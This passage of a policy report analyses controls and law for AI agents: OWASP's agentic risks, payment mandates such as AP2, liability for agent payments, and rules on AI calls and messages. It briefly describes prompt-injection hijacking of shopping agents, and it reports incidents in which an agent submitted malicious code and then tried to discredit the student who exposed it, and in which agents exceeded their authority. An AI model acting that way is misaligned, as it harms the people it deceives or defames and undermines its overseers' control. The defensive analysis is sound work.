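The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of common website flaws, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Two entries directly concern access to tools. The second entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, such as deleting records with a tool meant for tidying them. The third, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers agents that gain or inherit more authority than they should have, such as when a helper agent receives all of its parent agent's access.

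The other entries are hijacked goals, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. The list includes advice on prevention, and a security team can use it to check for types of failure the team has overlooked. But it sets no thresholds, so two companies could both say they had addressed tool misuse when one had capped its agent's deletions at ten a day and the other had added a sentence to the prompt.

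### Harmful actions with valid permission

Better identity standards would fix many of the problems with agents' access, including shared logins, permanent keys and helpers with too much authority. They would do much less about an agent that misuses access it properly holds. MCP's checks, like the capability test, miss harmful combinations of permitted actions. Several readers made a similar point in comments on NIST's August post. One of them, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, argued that identifying an agent and granting it access does not establish its authority to take a particular consequential action.

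The procedure also doesn't cover totals, because the tool server checks each request separately. The new headers let a gateway easily count how often an agent calls a tool, which would be enough to cap deletions or emails but not spending, because the amount is inside the message rather than in the headers.

Some responses to NIST's concept paper propose going further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to its user's declared intent. An agent asked to summarise a file would then have no permission to send it anywhere. Turning a loose request into exact permissions is difficult, as Progent's results on AgentDyn showed.

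*Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, by Kotz, reports that two industry coalitions asked instead for logs that distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did. Such logs would help assign responsibility after a loss, but they would not prevent it. If Mythos 5 had carried a signed identity when it submitted malicious code, the maintainer could have contacted the UK institute at once. GitHub would still have accepted the submission, because anyone with an account may propose a change.

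## Payment protocols and the law on agents that spend

When someone buys online with a card, the shop and the bank assume that a person chose the goods and agreed to the price. If an agent makes the purchase, they also need to know what its user authorised. Merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). It can be supplied by a payment mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within which limits.

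Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses such mandates, in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. An alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa now develops the specification.

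### One purchase, step by step

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which a user wants an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers for no more than $200 while the user is away.

1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the permitted merchant. The payment mandate names the merchant again and sets the $200 limit. Both expire after an hour.
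2. An approval screen shows the mandates to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary software has to run this screen, not a language model. It signs the mandates and ties them to this agent's key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it: one pair at $199, with 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for that exact cart.
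5. The user's wallet provider compares the payment with the user's limits and issues a payment token if it complies. It may also pass the payment mandate to the card network.
6. The merchant compares the cart with the checkout mandate and charges the token. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both of the agent's mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's signed cart, so a thief cannot use the payment authorisation for different goods. The merchant sees what the user wanted to buy, and the wallet provider and the network see what the user agreed to pay. A card issuer can learn that an agent was involved and ask the user for further confirmation without needing to see the shopping list.

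If the user is present, they see the finished cart and sign the mandates for it themselves, so nobody has to work out whether the purchase fits earlier instructions. According to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

Consumer products still rely mostly on the user being present to approve payments. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and users approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that spending limits and pre-approved purchases are planned but have no release date. Consumers may prefer to approve payments themselves, since PYMNTS found that 56% would let an agent search and compare products but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

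In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user agreed to, what the merchant offered and what each party accepted. They would quickly settle a claim that the agent had paid $250 when its limit was $200, but not a claim that the shoes were fake or that the agent had overlooked a cheaper pair. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves others to define the dispute procedure, how long each party must keep its records and how anyone would retrieve them.

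### What a mandate can limit

Besides the amount and the payee, a mandate can restrict the items, payment methods, dates and frequency of the agent's purchases. It can also set a total budget for repeated purchases. A company that checks a mandate must refuse any payment whose limits it does not understand, and it can then ask the user to approve the purchase.

The budget in AP2's *Payment Mandate* limits the agent's total spending under one mandate and never resets. A user who wants to allow $300 a month for groceries has to sign a new one-month mandate each month. A daily cap, like the one that limited the hypothetical purchasing agent's losses, would require a new one-day mandate each day.

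Developers can also confuse AP2's units. The protocol defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example of a budget is in dollars. A developer who entered a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, could let the agent spend $100,000.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to do all the checking. If a hijacked agent tries to pay an unlisted merchant or exceed the limit, the wallet provider should reject the payment, because the check runs outside the model and the agent cannot edit the limits after the user has signed them.

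Because the agent drafts the mandate, an agent hijacked before the user signs could propose the wrong payee or too high a limit. The user would have to notice, and experiments on approval prompts suggest that many would not.

The other weak point is reuse of a mandate. AP2 makes the software around the shopping agent mainly responsible for preventing the use of one mandate for several purchases at once. Wallet providers, networks and processors may reject the extra purchases but do not have to. An agent supplier's careless software could therefore weaken a limit that appears secure.

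### How the other schemes compare

OpenAI and Stripe maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which handles the checkout between a buyer, an agent and a merchant. Its Shared Payment Token lets the merchant charge the buyer without the agent revealing the card details. Under their 2025 specification, each token works for one merchant, up to a set amount and until a set time. The token protects a particular checkout well, but it is not a signed record of the user's wider instructions.

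Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe how an approved agent signs its messages so that a merchant can distinguish it from a malicious bot. Visa's contractual rules of 24 October 2026, as Chargeflow summarises them, require companies that offer agents that make payments to obtain the cardholder's consent, verify the cardholder's identity and follow only the criteria the cardholder has set. Instructions must have an expiry date, and order confirmations must remain available for at least 120 days. US consumers generally have 60 days from a statement to report a problem, so the confirmation should still be available then.

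Mastercard's Agent Pay uses registered agents and card tokens. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, which links a consumer's identity, their instructions and the outcome of the transaction in one tamper-resistant record (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*). Mastercard developed it with Google to work with AP2 and has contributed it to FIDO.

Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to match the value of a currency such as the dollar. Under x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a web service responds to a request with a price. The agent signs a transfer for that amount and sends the request again. The protocol suits very small payments between programs, such as a fraction of a cent for one piece of data. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which a mandate governs an x402 payment.

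| Scheme | Amount cap | Payee limit | Expiry | Revocation | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Per payment and per mandate | Yes | Yes; as short as the task allows | Shopping agent should let users manage mandates; no standard cancellation message | Depends on the payment method |
| ACP | Per token | One merchant per token | Yes | Token can be cancelled before use | Refund or card dispute |
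| Visa | If the cardholder sets one | If the cardholder sets one | Required | Cardholder can cancel repeated purchases | Refund or card dispute |
| Mastercard | If the user's instructions set one | If the user's instructions set one | If the user's instructions set one | Issuer can suspend the card token | Refund or card dispute |
| x402 alone | Amount fixed in each transfer; no total | Recipient fixed in each transfer | Signed transfer can lapse | Only before settlement, usually seconds | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

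All five can limit a single payment, but they differ more in how someone withdraws permission or recovers the money. A user who cancels an AP2 mandate depends on the shopping agent to stop using it. Short expiry times reduce this problem, because a forgotten mandate is much less dangerous if it lasts an hour rather than a year.

A merchant will probably have to support several of these schemes. PYMNTS does not expect a single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). McConvey (2026) reported that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their protocols compatible (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

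### Who bears the loss in the United States

If an agent pays $2,000 on a $200 bill, or pays the wrong firm, who loses the money depends largely on the type of account it came from.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief makes a payment, the consumer can lose at most $50 if they report it within two business days, and up to $500 if they report it later. A consumer who misses the 60-day deadline can lose everything the thief takes after it.

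These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Under the official commentary in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If the same rule applies to agents, the user is liable for the whole $2,000. Switching off the agent in its own app would not end the user's liability for any payments it still made, because the rule requires notice to the bank.

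Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which is more favourable to the user. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers payments by an agent that went beyond its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss.

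Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. A company whose agent holds valid credentials should therefore rely on its own spending limits rather than on refunds.

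Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for any action by the company that provides the paying agent. Chargeflow, which sells services that help merchants fight disputed charges, suggests that merchants cite this rule when a cardholder blames the agent. However, a card network's private rules cannot remove consumers' statutory rights. Visa added no new dispute procedure for agents.

The user might instead claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers this the real legal risk, because no statute settles it and courts would have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A signed mandate would not help much, because the user never thought to specify a longer connection.

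### Whether the user authorised the payment

Goodwin considers the law on disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, someone who gives their credentials to another person or to an AI agent has to accept the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank that they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, concluded in a January 2026 white paper, however, that it is uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to agents' payments. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly bear the risk of agents' mistakes. It points out that Regulation E can make banks liable for incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. That argument seems weaker when the bank did exactly what the agent asked, because the bank's own transfer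 was then correct.

Part of the disagreement is about the commentary's reference to a "person" who exceeds their authority, since software is not a person. This does not clearly help the user. A court could treat the agent as the user's tool, so that the user made the payment, or treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received access. Either way, the user would probably bear the loss.

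The user has a better argument if the agent never had their card or bank login. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to start transfers. Someone who pastes a debit card number into an agent's settings has clearly given it an access device. But the consumer cannot use a token that works only for one agent, at one merchant, with a $200 limit. If a fault let the agent spend $2,000 with that token, the user could argue that they had never given anyone the means to do so.

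Goodwin's reading is therefore convincing for agents that hold a user's ordinary credentials, but less so for agents limited by a mandate. If regulators adopted this distinction, users would have a legal as well as a practical reason to choose limited tokens, and banks would have evidence of what each user had agreed to.

The company that supplies the agent may also have duties. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, Regulation E treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. A company that issued its own payment credentials to agents might meet that definition, and would then have to investigate errors as a bank does.

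US regulators have commented on agents' purchases but have not settled these questions. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents when it checked in November 2026. It reports that Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said in a September speech that liability, fraud and sign-in checks were open problems. Later that month, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws on agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, and said audit trails would show what had happened.

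### European and British rules

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way they had agreed with their provider. Somebody else can start the payment on the payer's behalf, so an agent can too. It can be unclear whether the user's consent covered a particular purchase. If it did not, the provider usually bears the loss unless the user acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, checks and liability need to change for agents. It had not responded by mid-November.

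EU law has much the same structure under the second Payment Services Directive. Three of its rules are directly relevant to agents' mistakes, and the first two also exist in British law.

- If an agent supplies the wrong account number, a bank that pays that account is not liable, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.
- If a payer authorises a payment taken by a merchant without specifying the exact amount, they can claim a refund when the amount is more than they could reasonably have expected. A user whose mandate allowed $200 would find it hard to argue that $199 was unexpected.
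- When a user has to authenticate an online payment, the authentication must be linked to a specific amount and payee. This suits a user who sees the final cart. A mandate that permits a range of prices and several merchants fits it badly, so some purchases made in the user's absence may need an exemption or another form of authorisation.

The European Commission proposed more specific rules in its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Chargeflow reports that consumers would choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, some contracts or none, and could change this setting at any time. If an agent's supplier had a conflict of interest, such as a fee from the merchant, it would have to disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation whatever the setting. Consumers would keep their usual rights even if they let the agent buy without confirmation. Fines could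 reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The rule on conflicts of interest would address a harm that mandates do not prevent, because a biased agent can choose a worse product without exceeding any limit. But the Act would not cover financial services or determine whether a contract is valid. It is still a proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after the final version takes effect.

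### Banks' own agents

Financial firms also use agents internally, where an error could affect many customers at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on good practice for AI in 2026. JPMorganChase's response of 22 July, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes controls the bank is building for more advanced agents.

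JPMorganChase wants firms to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people or ordinary software. It recommends keeping records of who authorised each material action, within what scope, and how that authority changed as it passed between agents. The current version of the payment protocol AP2 leaves out delegation between shopping agents, which the bank's proposal would cover.

Its containment proposals include restricting where an agent runs and which outside systems it can reach. Before an action takes effect, software would check that it fits the agent's purpose and authority. Firms might prohibit an action, require one or two people to approve it, or add other controls, depending on how serious and reversible it is. They would also need ways to suspend an agent or revoke its access.

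The bank recommends testing whether an agent that cannot finish a task recognises that a service has failed, avoids repeated retries and hands the task to a person or another process. Retrying a payment wrongly could mean paying the same bill twice. The incidents of summer 2026 also suggest that the point at which an agent gets stuck is dangerous, since several agents exceeded their authority when their permitted options ran out.

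JPMorganChase opposes requiring the same controls for every agent and asks the FSB to give illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements. It also wants policymakers to expect technology suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with the banks that use their systems, because a bank can't oversee systems it can't inspect. Flexibility makes sense for an agent that only summarises documents, but customers can't inspect a bank's agent that handles their money, so the bank's argument for minimum controls applies to them too. A regulator could require every agent that moves customers' money to have a limit on the total it can move and a tested way to stop it, and leave firms to decide how to build them.

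The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) from FINOS, the fintech open-source foundation, lists risks in more detail, with matching safeguards and links to regulations. One risk is "Denial of Wallet", in which heavy use of a paid service runs up unexpected costs. An agent stuck in a loop can do this by calling a paid model or data service thousands of times. The charges appear on the next bill, so no single payment needs approval. A payment mandate would therefore not cover them, and the deployer also needs a usage limit with the service provider.

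### Totals, manipulation and irreversible payments

Total spending is especially hard to limit when an agent buys from several shops. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases are within the limit, but a fourth could exceed it even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong, because that merchant does not know about purchases at other shops.

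EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks including Visa and Mastercard, published a draft framework for payments by AI agents on 1 September 2026. It proposes a service where merchants and issuers could look up and update a shared record of what the consumer had authorised. The draft creates no requirements yet (Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*).

Even with a working version, separate permissions for several agents could together allow more spending than the user intended, and a record shared between card companies would not include payments by bank transfer or stablecoin.

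The payment provider Dakota gives each payee a separate budget, so adding a payee would increase the total an agent could spend without anyone approving a larger amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the spending rule also caps the total amount or number of payments across all payees. It treats replacing a payee as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

Users who want to cap their total spending across several services can do so more simply today by giving all their agents access to a single account with a small balance and no overdraft. The account limits the total whatever protocol each agent uses, and does not depend on merchants or agent suppliers sharing information. However, the limit does not cover bills that arrive later, and one agent can use up money that another needs.

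Purchases that an agent has been manipulated into making are harder to deal with. A planted instruction might cause a shopping agent to choose a poor product from an approved merchant at a permitted price. AP2's documentation acknowledges that this can happen, and the protocol relies on the mandate to limit the loss. In a dispute, all the signatures would be genuine and the purchase would be within every limit, so the evidence would favour the merchant. The user would need other evidence that somebody had deceived the agent, such as a log of the pages it read.

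US law does not clearly protect the user in that case either. The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who makes it obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery. With prompt injection, the attacker never obtains the card or token, because the agent makes the payment. A consumer could argue that the attacker started the transfer, but a bank could reply that the consumer chose to trust an agent that can be deceived. A regulator could settle this by treating payments made by a hijacked agent as fraud, at least when the user had set reasonable limits.

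Whether a payment can be reversed depends more on the payment method than on the mandate. A card purchase that goes wrong can lead to a refund or a formal dispute. Stablecoins sent to the wrong address stay there unless the recipient returns them, even if the user can prove they never authorised the transfer. AP2's developers also plan to support instant bank transfers, which are hard to recover once the recipient has moved the money.

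AP2's limit on payment methods is a partial remedy. A user can restrict a shopping agent to credit cards and reserve stablecoins for an agent whose wallet holds a few dollars. For larger irreversible transfers, the payment provider could briefly hold the money and notify the user through a channel the agent does not control. The delay would be too long for a program buying data by the second, but a person paying a new supplier can usually wait an hour.

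## Rules for agents that contact people

An email service could hold an agent's message before delivering it, just as a payment provider can hold a large transfer for an hour. Once the recipient has read the message, it can't be reversed the way a payment can be refunded. A correction may come too late if the recipient has already replied with private information or believed a false story about a colleague.

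Recipients also never agreed to deal with an agent, and they bear most of the burden. If an agent sends 500 emails that each take half a minute to read, it uses up more than four hours of other people's time and costs its deployer almost nothing. When contact is this cheap, its volume can grow very large. People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

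An allowlist of recipients works well for an agent that writes only to known suppliers, but not for one that has to find new suppliers, answer strangers or post in public. For those agents, the laws that govern the messages themselves matter a lot.

### AI voices in phone calls

US law is strictest about calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to have consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a mobile phone. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. AI voices are therefore lawful with consent. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling does not ban them, despite the headline of the FCC's announcement, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

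The consent rule applies to any person who makes such a call, so it covers an agent acting for a private user. A draft order of September 2026, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall, even if the caller did not use an autodialer (equipment that generates numbers at random or in sequence and dials them). The Congressional Research Service counts a call with a cloned voice only if the caller also used an autodialer. The Act's wording supports the FCC's reading, because it lists autodialers and artificial voices as alternatives. But the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a judge could disagree.

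Suppose someone asks an agent to call plumbers. The agent can generally call a firm's office landline, because the consent rule mainly protects mobile phones and homes. If a plumber works from a mobile, the agent needs the plumber's consent. Advertising the number arguably invites calls, but it is unclear whether this covers calls that use an AI voice. If it does not, the plumber could claim $500 per call, and a court could triple that for a wilful violation.

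Since 2024 the FCC has considered both stricter and looser rules. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed that callers disclose the use of an AI voice at the start of each call. Callers already have to identify themselves, but not the technology they use. The Congressional Research Service's account of the rules on AI calls as of May 2026 includes no duty to disclose AI use, though it describes a pending bill, the QUIET Act, that would create one. In October 2025 the FCC proposed simplifying or removing several call rules it considered outdated, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*.

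The latest change, which takes effect on 25 November 2026, lets callers limit how people withdraw consent. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, a caller may designate one method, such as a website, and disregard requests made any other way, provided that it clearly discloses the method. Someone who tells a voice agent never to call again may therefore have to repeat the request on a website, even if the agent understood it.

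### Email and text messages

The main US law on commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, does not require consent. Senders must identify themselves accurately, avoid misleading subject lines, label advertisements, include a postal address, and stop within ten business days if the recipient opts out. Regulators, states and internet providers enforce the Act, and recipients cannot sue under it.

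The Act also covers private people, but mainly when the primary purpose of their email is to advertise or promote something. If an agent promotes its owner's freelance business, the owner has to comply. The Act mostly doesn't apply to an agent that sends complaints, asks strangers for favours or argues with a local councillor, however many emails it sends.

The consent rule for calls covers text messages only if the sender uses an autodialer. An agent that finds its recipients one at a time on web pages probably does not use one, so it could need consent to call a plumber's mobile phone but not to text it. The rules that require phone companies to block texts from certain suspicious numbers do not cover messages sent through apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage.

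### Disclosure under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but left the main disclosure duties in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

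The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. For example, an email could carry an AI label at the top. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. A provider that cannot predict when its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

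These details have less legal force than the duty itself. Article 50 requires that people know they are dealing with AI, but the duty to name the person behind the agent comes from the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) specifies that they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. Even so, the person's name may be more useful to a recipient who wants the messages to stop.

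Article 50 also covers an agent acting for a private person, because the duty falls on the provider. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, but this exemption does not extend to the company that supplied their agent. The article also covers open-source systems. It is less clear who has to comply when someone assembles an agent at home from open-source parts, since the article places no duty on those who supply only components.

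The guidelines also exempt AI-written replies from disclosure if a person has properly reviewed them and sent them as the main correspondent. They warn providers against avoiding disclosure merely because a person could review the replies. A quick click on an approval prompt should not count as proper review, because people often approve such prompts without checking them.

### State disclosure laws

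California's 2018 bot law applies to anyone, including private users. It forbids misleading someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot satisfies the law. The law covers public websites and apps, so it probably does not apply to email or phone calls. It also does not cover an agent that pressures someone for reasons other than a purchase or a vote.

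Utah and Maine regulate businesses instead. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations. Maine forbids using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. Neither state's rules cover a private person's agent that writes to a landlord.

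| Rule | Main requirement | Agent acting for a private person |
|---|---|---|
| US call law | Consent before an AI voice calls a mobile phone | Covered |
| US email law | Accurate sender details and an opt-out | Covered mainly when it advertises or promotes something |
| Article 50 | People know they are dealing with AI | Covered through the agent's provider |
| California | No hidden bots used to deceive people about sales or votes | Covered in those cases |
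| Utah and Maine | Disclosure to consumers | Generally not covered |

### When an agent's statement binds its deployer

An agent can commit its deployer to a contract that no one has read. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also supports such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

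If an agent offers to buy 1,000 chairs when its deployer wanted 100, and the seller accepts, the deployer is probably bound unless the seller knew or should have known that the offer was a mistake. The uniform act lets an individual undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it has no similar rule for a deployer whose own agent made the error. Neither act directly settles whether an offer is attributable to the deployer if an outsider hijacked the agent through prompt injection.

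A deployer can owe damages for its agent's false statement even without a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

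The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer who had approached the airline. A stranger who relies on an unsolicited message may find it harder to show that the sender owed them a duty of care. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted on X about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court held the company responsible for the post.

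A deployer can reduce this risk by controlling what the agent can promise. Software could insert prices from an approved list, and each offer could state that it becomes final only when a named employee confirms it. After *Moffatt*, that warning should be in the message rather than on a page the recipient may never open.

### What developers require before a message is sent

Developers' policies cover some conduct that the law does not. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy required customer-facing chatbots and outward-facing agents to disclose that they were AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited using its services for spam, harassment and defamation. These are contracts between the developer and its customer, so a person contacted by an agent cannot enforce them. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, there may be no company that can close their account.

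Product settings are closer to containment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it asked for permission before consequential actions and required users to watch while it did certain critical tasks, such as sending email. Anthropic's browser agent, announced the following month, asked for permission before publishing anything or sharing personal data.

Approval prompts protect users from sending messages they would regret. They give recipients less protection, because a user who wants to send a fortieth message to a former landlord will approve it. Singapore's guidance has the same limitation, since it recommends that the deployer's own staff approve outgoing communications.

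### Limits on volume, pressure and published claims

A few rules do limit numbers, but each covers a narrow area:

- FCC rules allow no more than three non-commercial calls with an artificial voice to a home landline in any 30 days without consent.
- US debt collectors who call someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt are presumed to be breaking the law.
- A US criminal law on deceptive commercial email applies above 100 messages in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. It does not limit honest messages.

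Email companies set broader limits. Google limits a personal Gmail account to about 500 messages a day, whatever model the agent uses. This protects Google's service from bulk senders, but an agent could still send all 500 messages to one person.

Harassment laws restrict pressure on individuals. The Congressional Research Service notes that repeated, threatening or harassing calls are illegal even when the caller would otherwise be allowed to call. But many of these laws depend on intent. One federal offence covers repeated calls or messages made "solely to harass" a specific person. If a user told an agent to get a refund and did not know that it had written to the shop's owner 60 times, the user would probably not have that intent.

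Published claims raise a similar problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, an agent tried to discredit the student who had exposed its malicious code. A deployer can be liable for defamation if its agent publishes a damaging falsehood, but in the United States a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is hard to prove if no human read the post before it was published. A court might consider it reckless to let an agent publish accusations unread, but neither the deployer nor the person accused can be sure how it would rule.

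Article 50 also requires professional deployers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. No label is needed if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exception gives publishers a reason to review what an agent writes. However, the rule does not require a labelled accusation to be true, and it exempts private users.

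Existing law therefore deals fairly well with hidden AI voices, misleading advertising and broken promises, but it does little for someone who receives too many honest, clearly labelled messages from an agent that is not selling anything.

### Proposals and objections

Most current proposals would extend disclosure or consent requirements. The privacy group EPIC asked the FCC to require explicit consent for calls that use interactive AI or clone a particular person's voice, as well as disclosure during the call. EPIC considers simpler AI calls, such as appointment reminders, less risky. This distinction is sensible because an interactive voice, unlike a recording, can answer objections and keep pressing.

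Political groups are pressing for looser rules. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative organisation, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. It argued that the present rules dampen free speech and that AI calls could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The National Consumer Law Center warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic familiar voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). In 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary.

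The petition to the FCC on political AI calls offers call limits and opt-outs, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), so even a group that wants looser rules accepts some limit on volume. An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

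The free-speech objection is stronger against requiring every agent to name its user than against requiring a less intrusive label that identifies only the AI. Naming users would prevent people from using an agent to criticise an employer or official anonymously, and the US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets. In 2020 the Court also struck out an exception to the robocall ban that favoured calls about government debts, but left the ban itself in place. A limit that applies regardless of content would therefore be easier to defend than one with exceptions for favoured subjects.

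Ordinary users also object that AI labels could hurt the people who benefit most from the technology. Someone who writes poor English or finds phone calls difficult may depend on an agent to deal with a landlord or a hospital, and the agent can't help if recipients learn to ignore anything labelled as AI. The FCC's 2024 proposal would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent rule when they use an artificial voice to communicate. A similar exemption would make sense in any wider rule, though the FCC asked whether scammers might abuse the one it proposed.

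A limit on unanswered messages would place little burden on these users. For example, the software that sends an agent's messages could allow three to any one stranger, then refuse more until the stranger replies or the user writes personally. Few people need an agent to send a fourth message to a stranger who hasn't answered, and exceptions could cover emergencies and legal notices. A request to stop would end contact through every channel, including email and text. The software could also hold posts that accuse a named person until the user has read them in full.

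Building the limit into email services and agent products would also avoid relying on fines, which US authorities rarely collect. The FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Department of Justice between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued collection in two. Phone companies already voluntarily look for warning signs such as a burst of calls from one number.

A limit on messages from each sender would still not protect a recipient whom many agents contact at once. If 10,000 people ask their agents to find a cheap roofer, one small firm could receive 10,000 enquiries even if each agent wrote to it only once. Only a company that handles many of those messages, such as an email service or a large agent provider, could see the total and slow them down. It would have to count messages by recipient across its customers, which it could do without reading the messages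 themselves.

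## Rules for changing files and other people's systems

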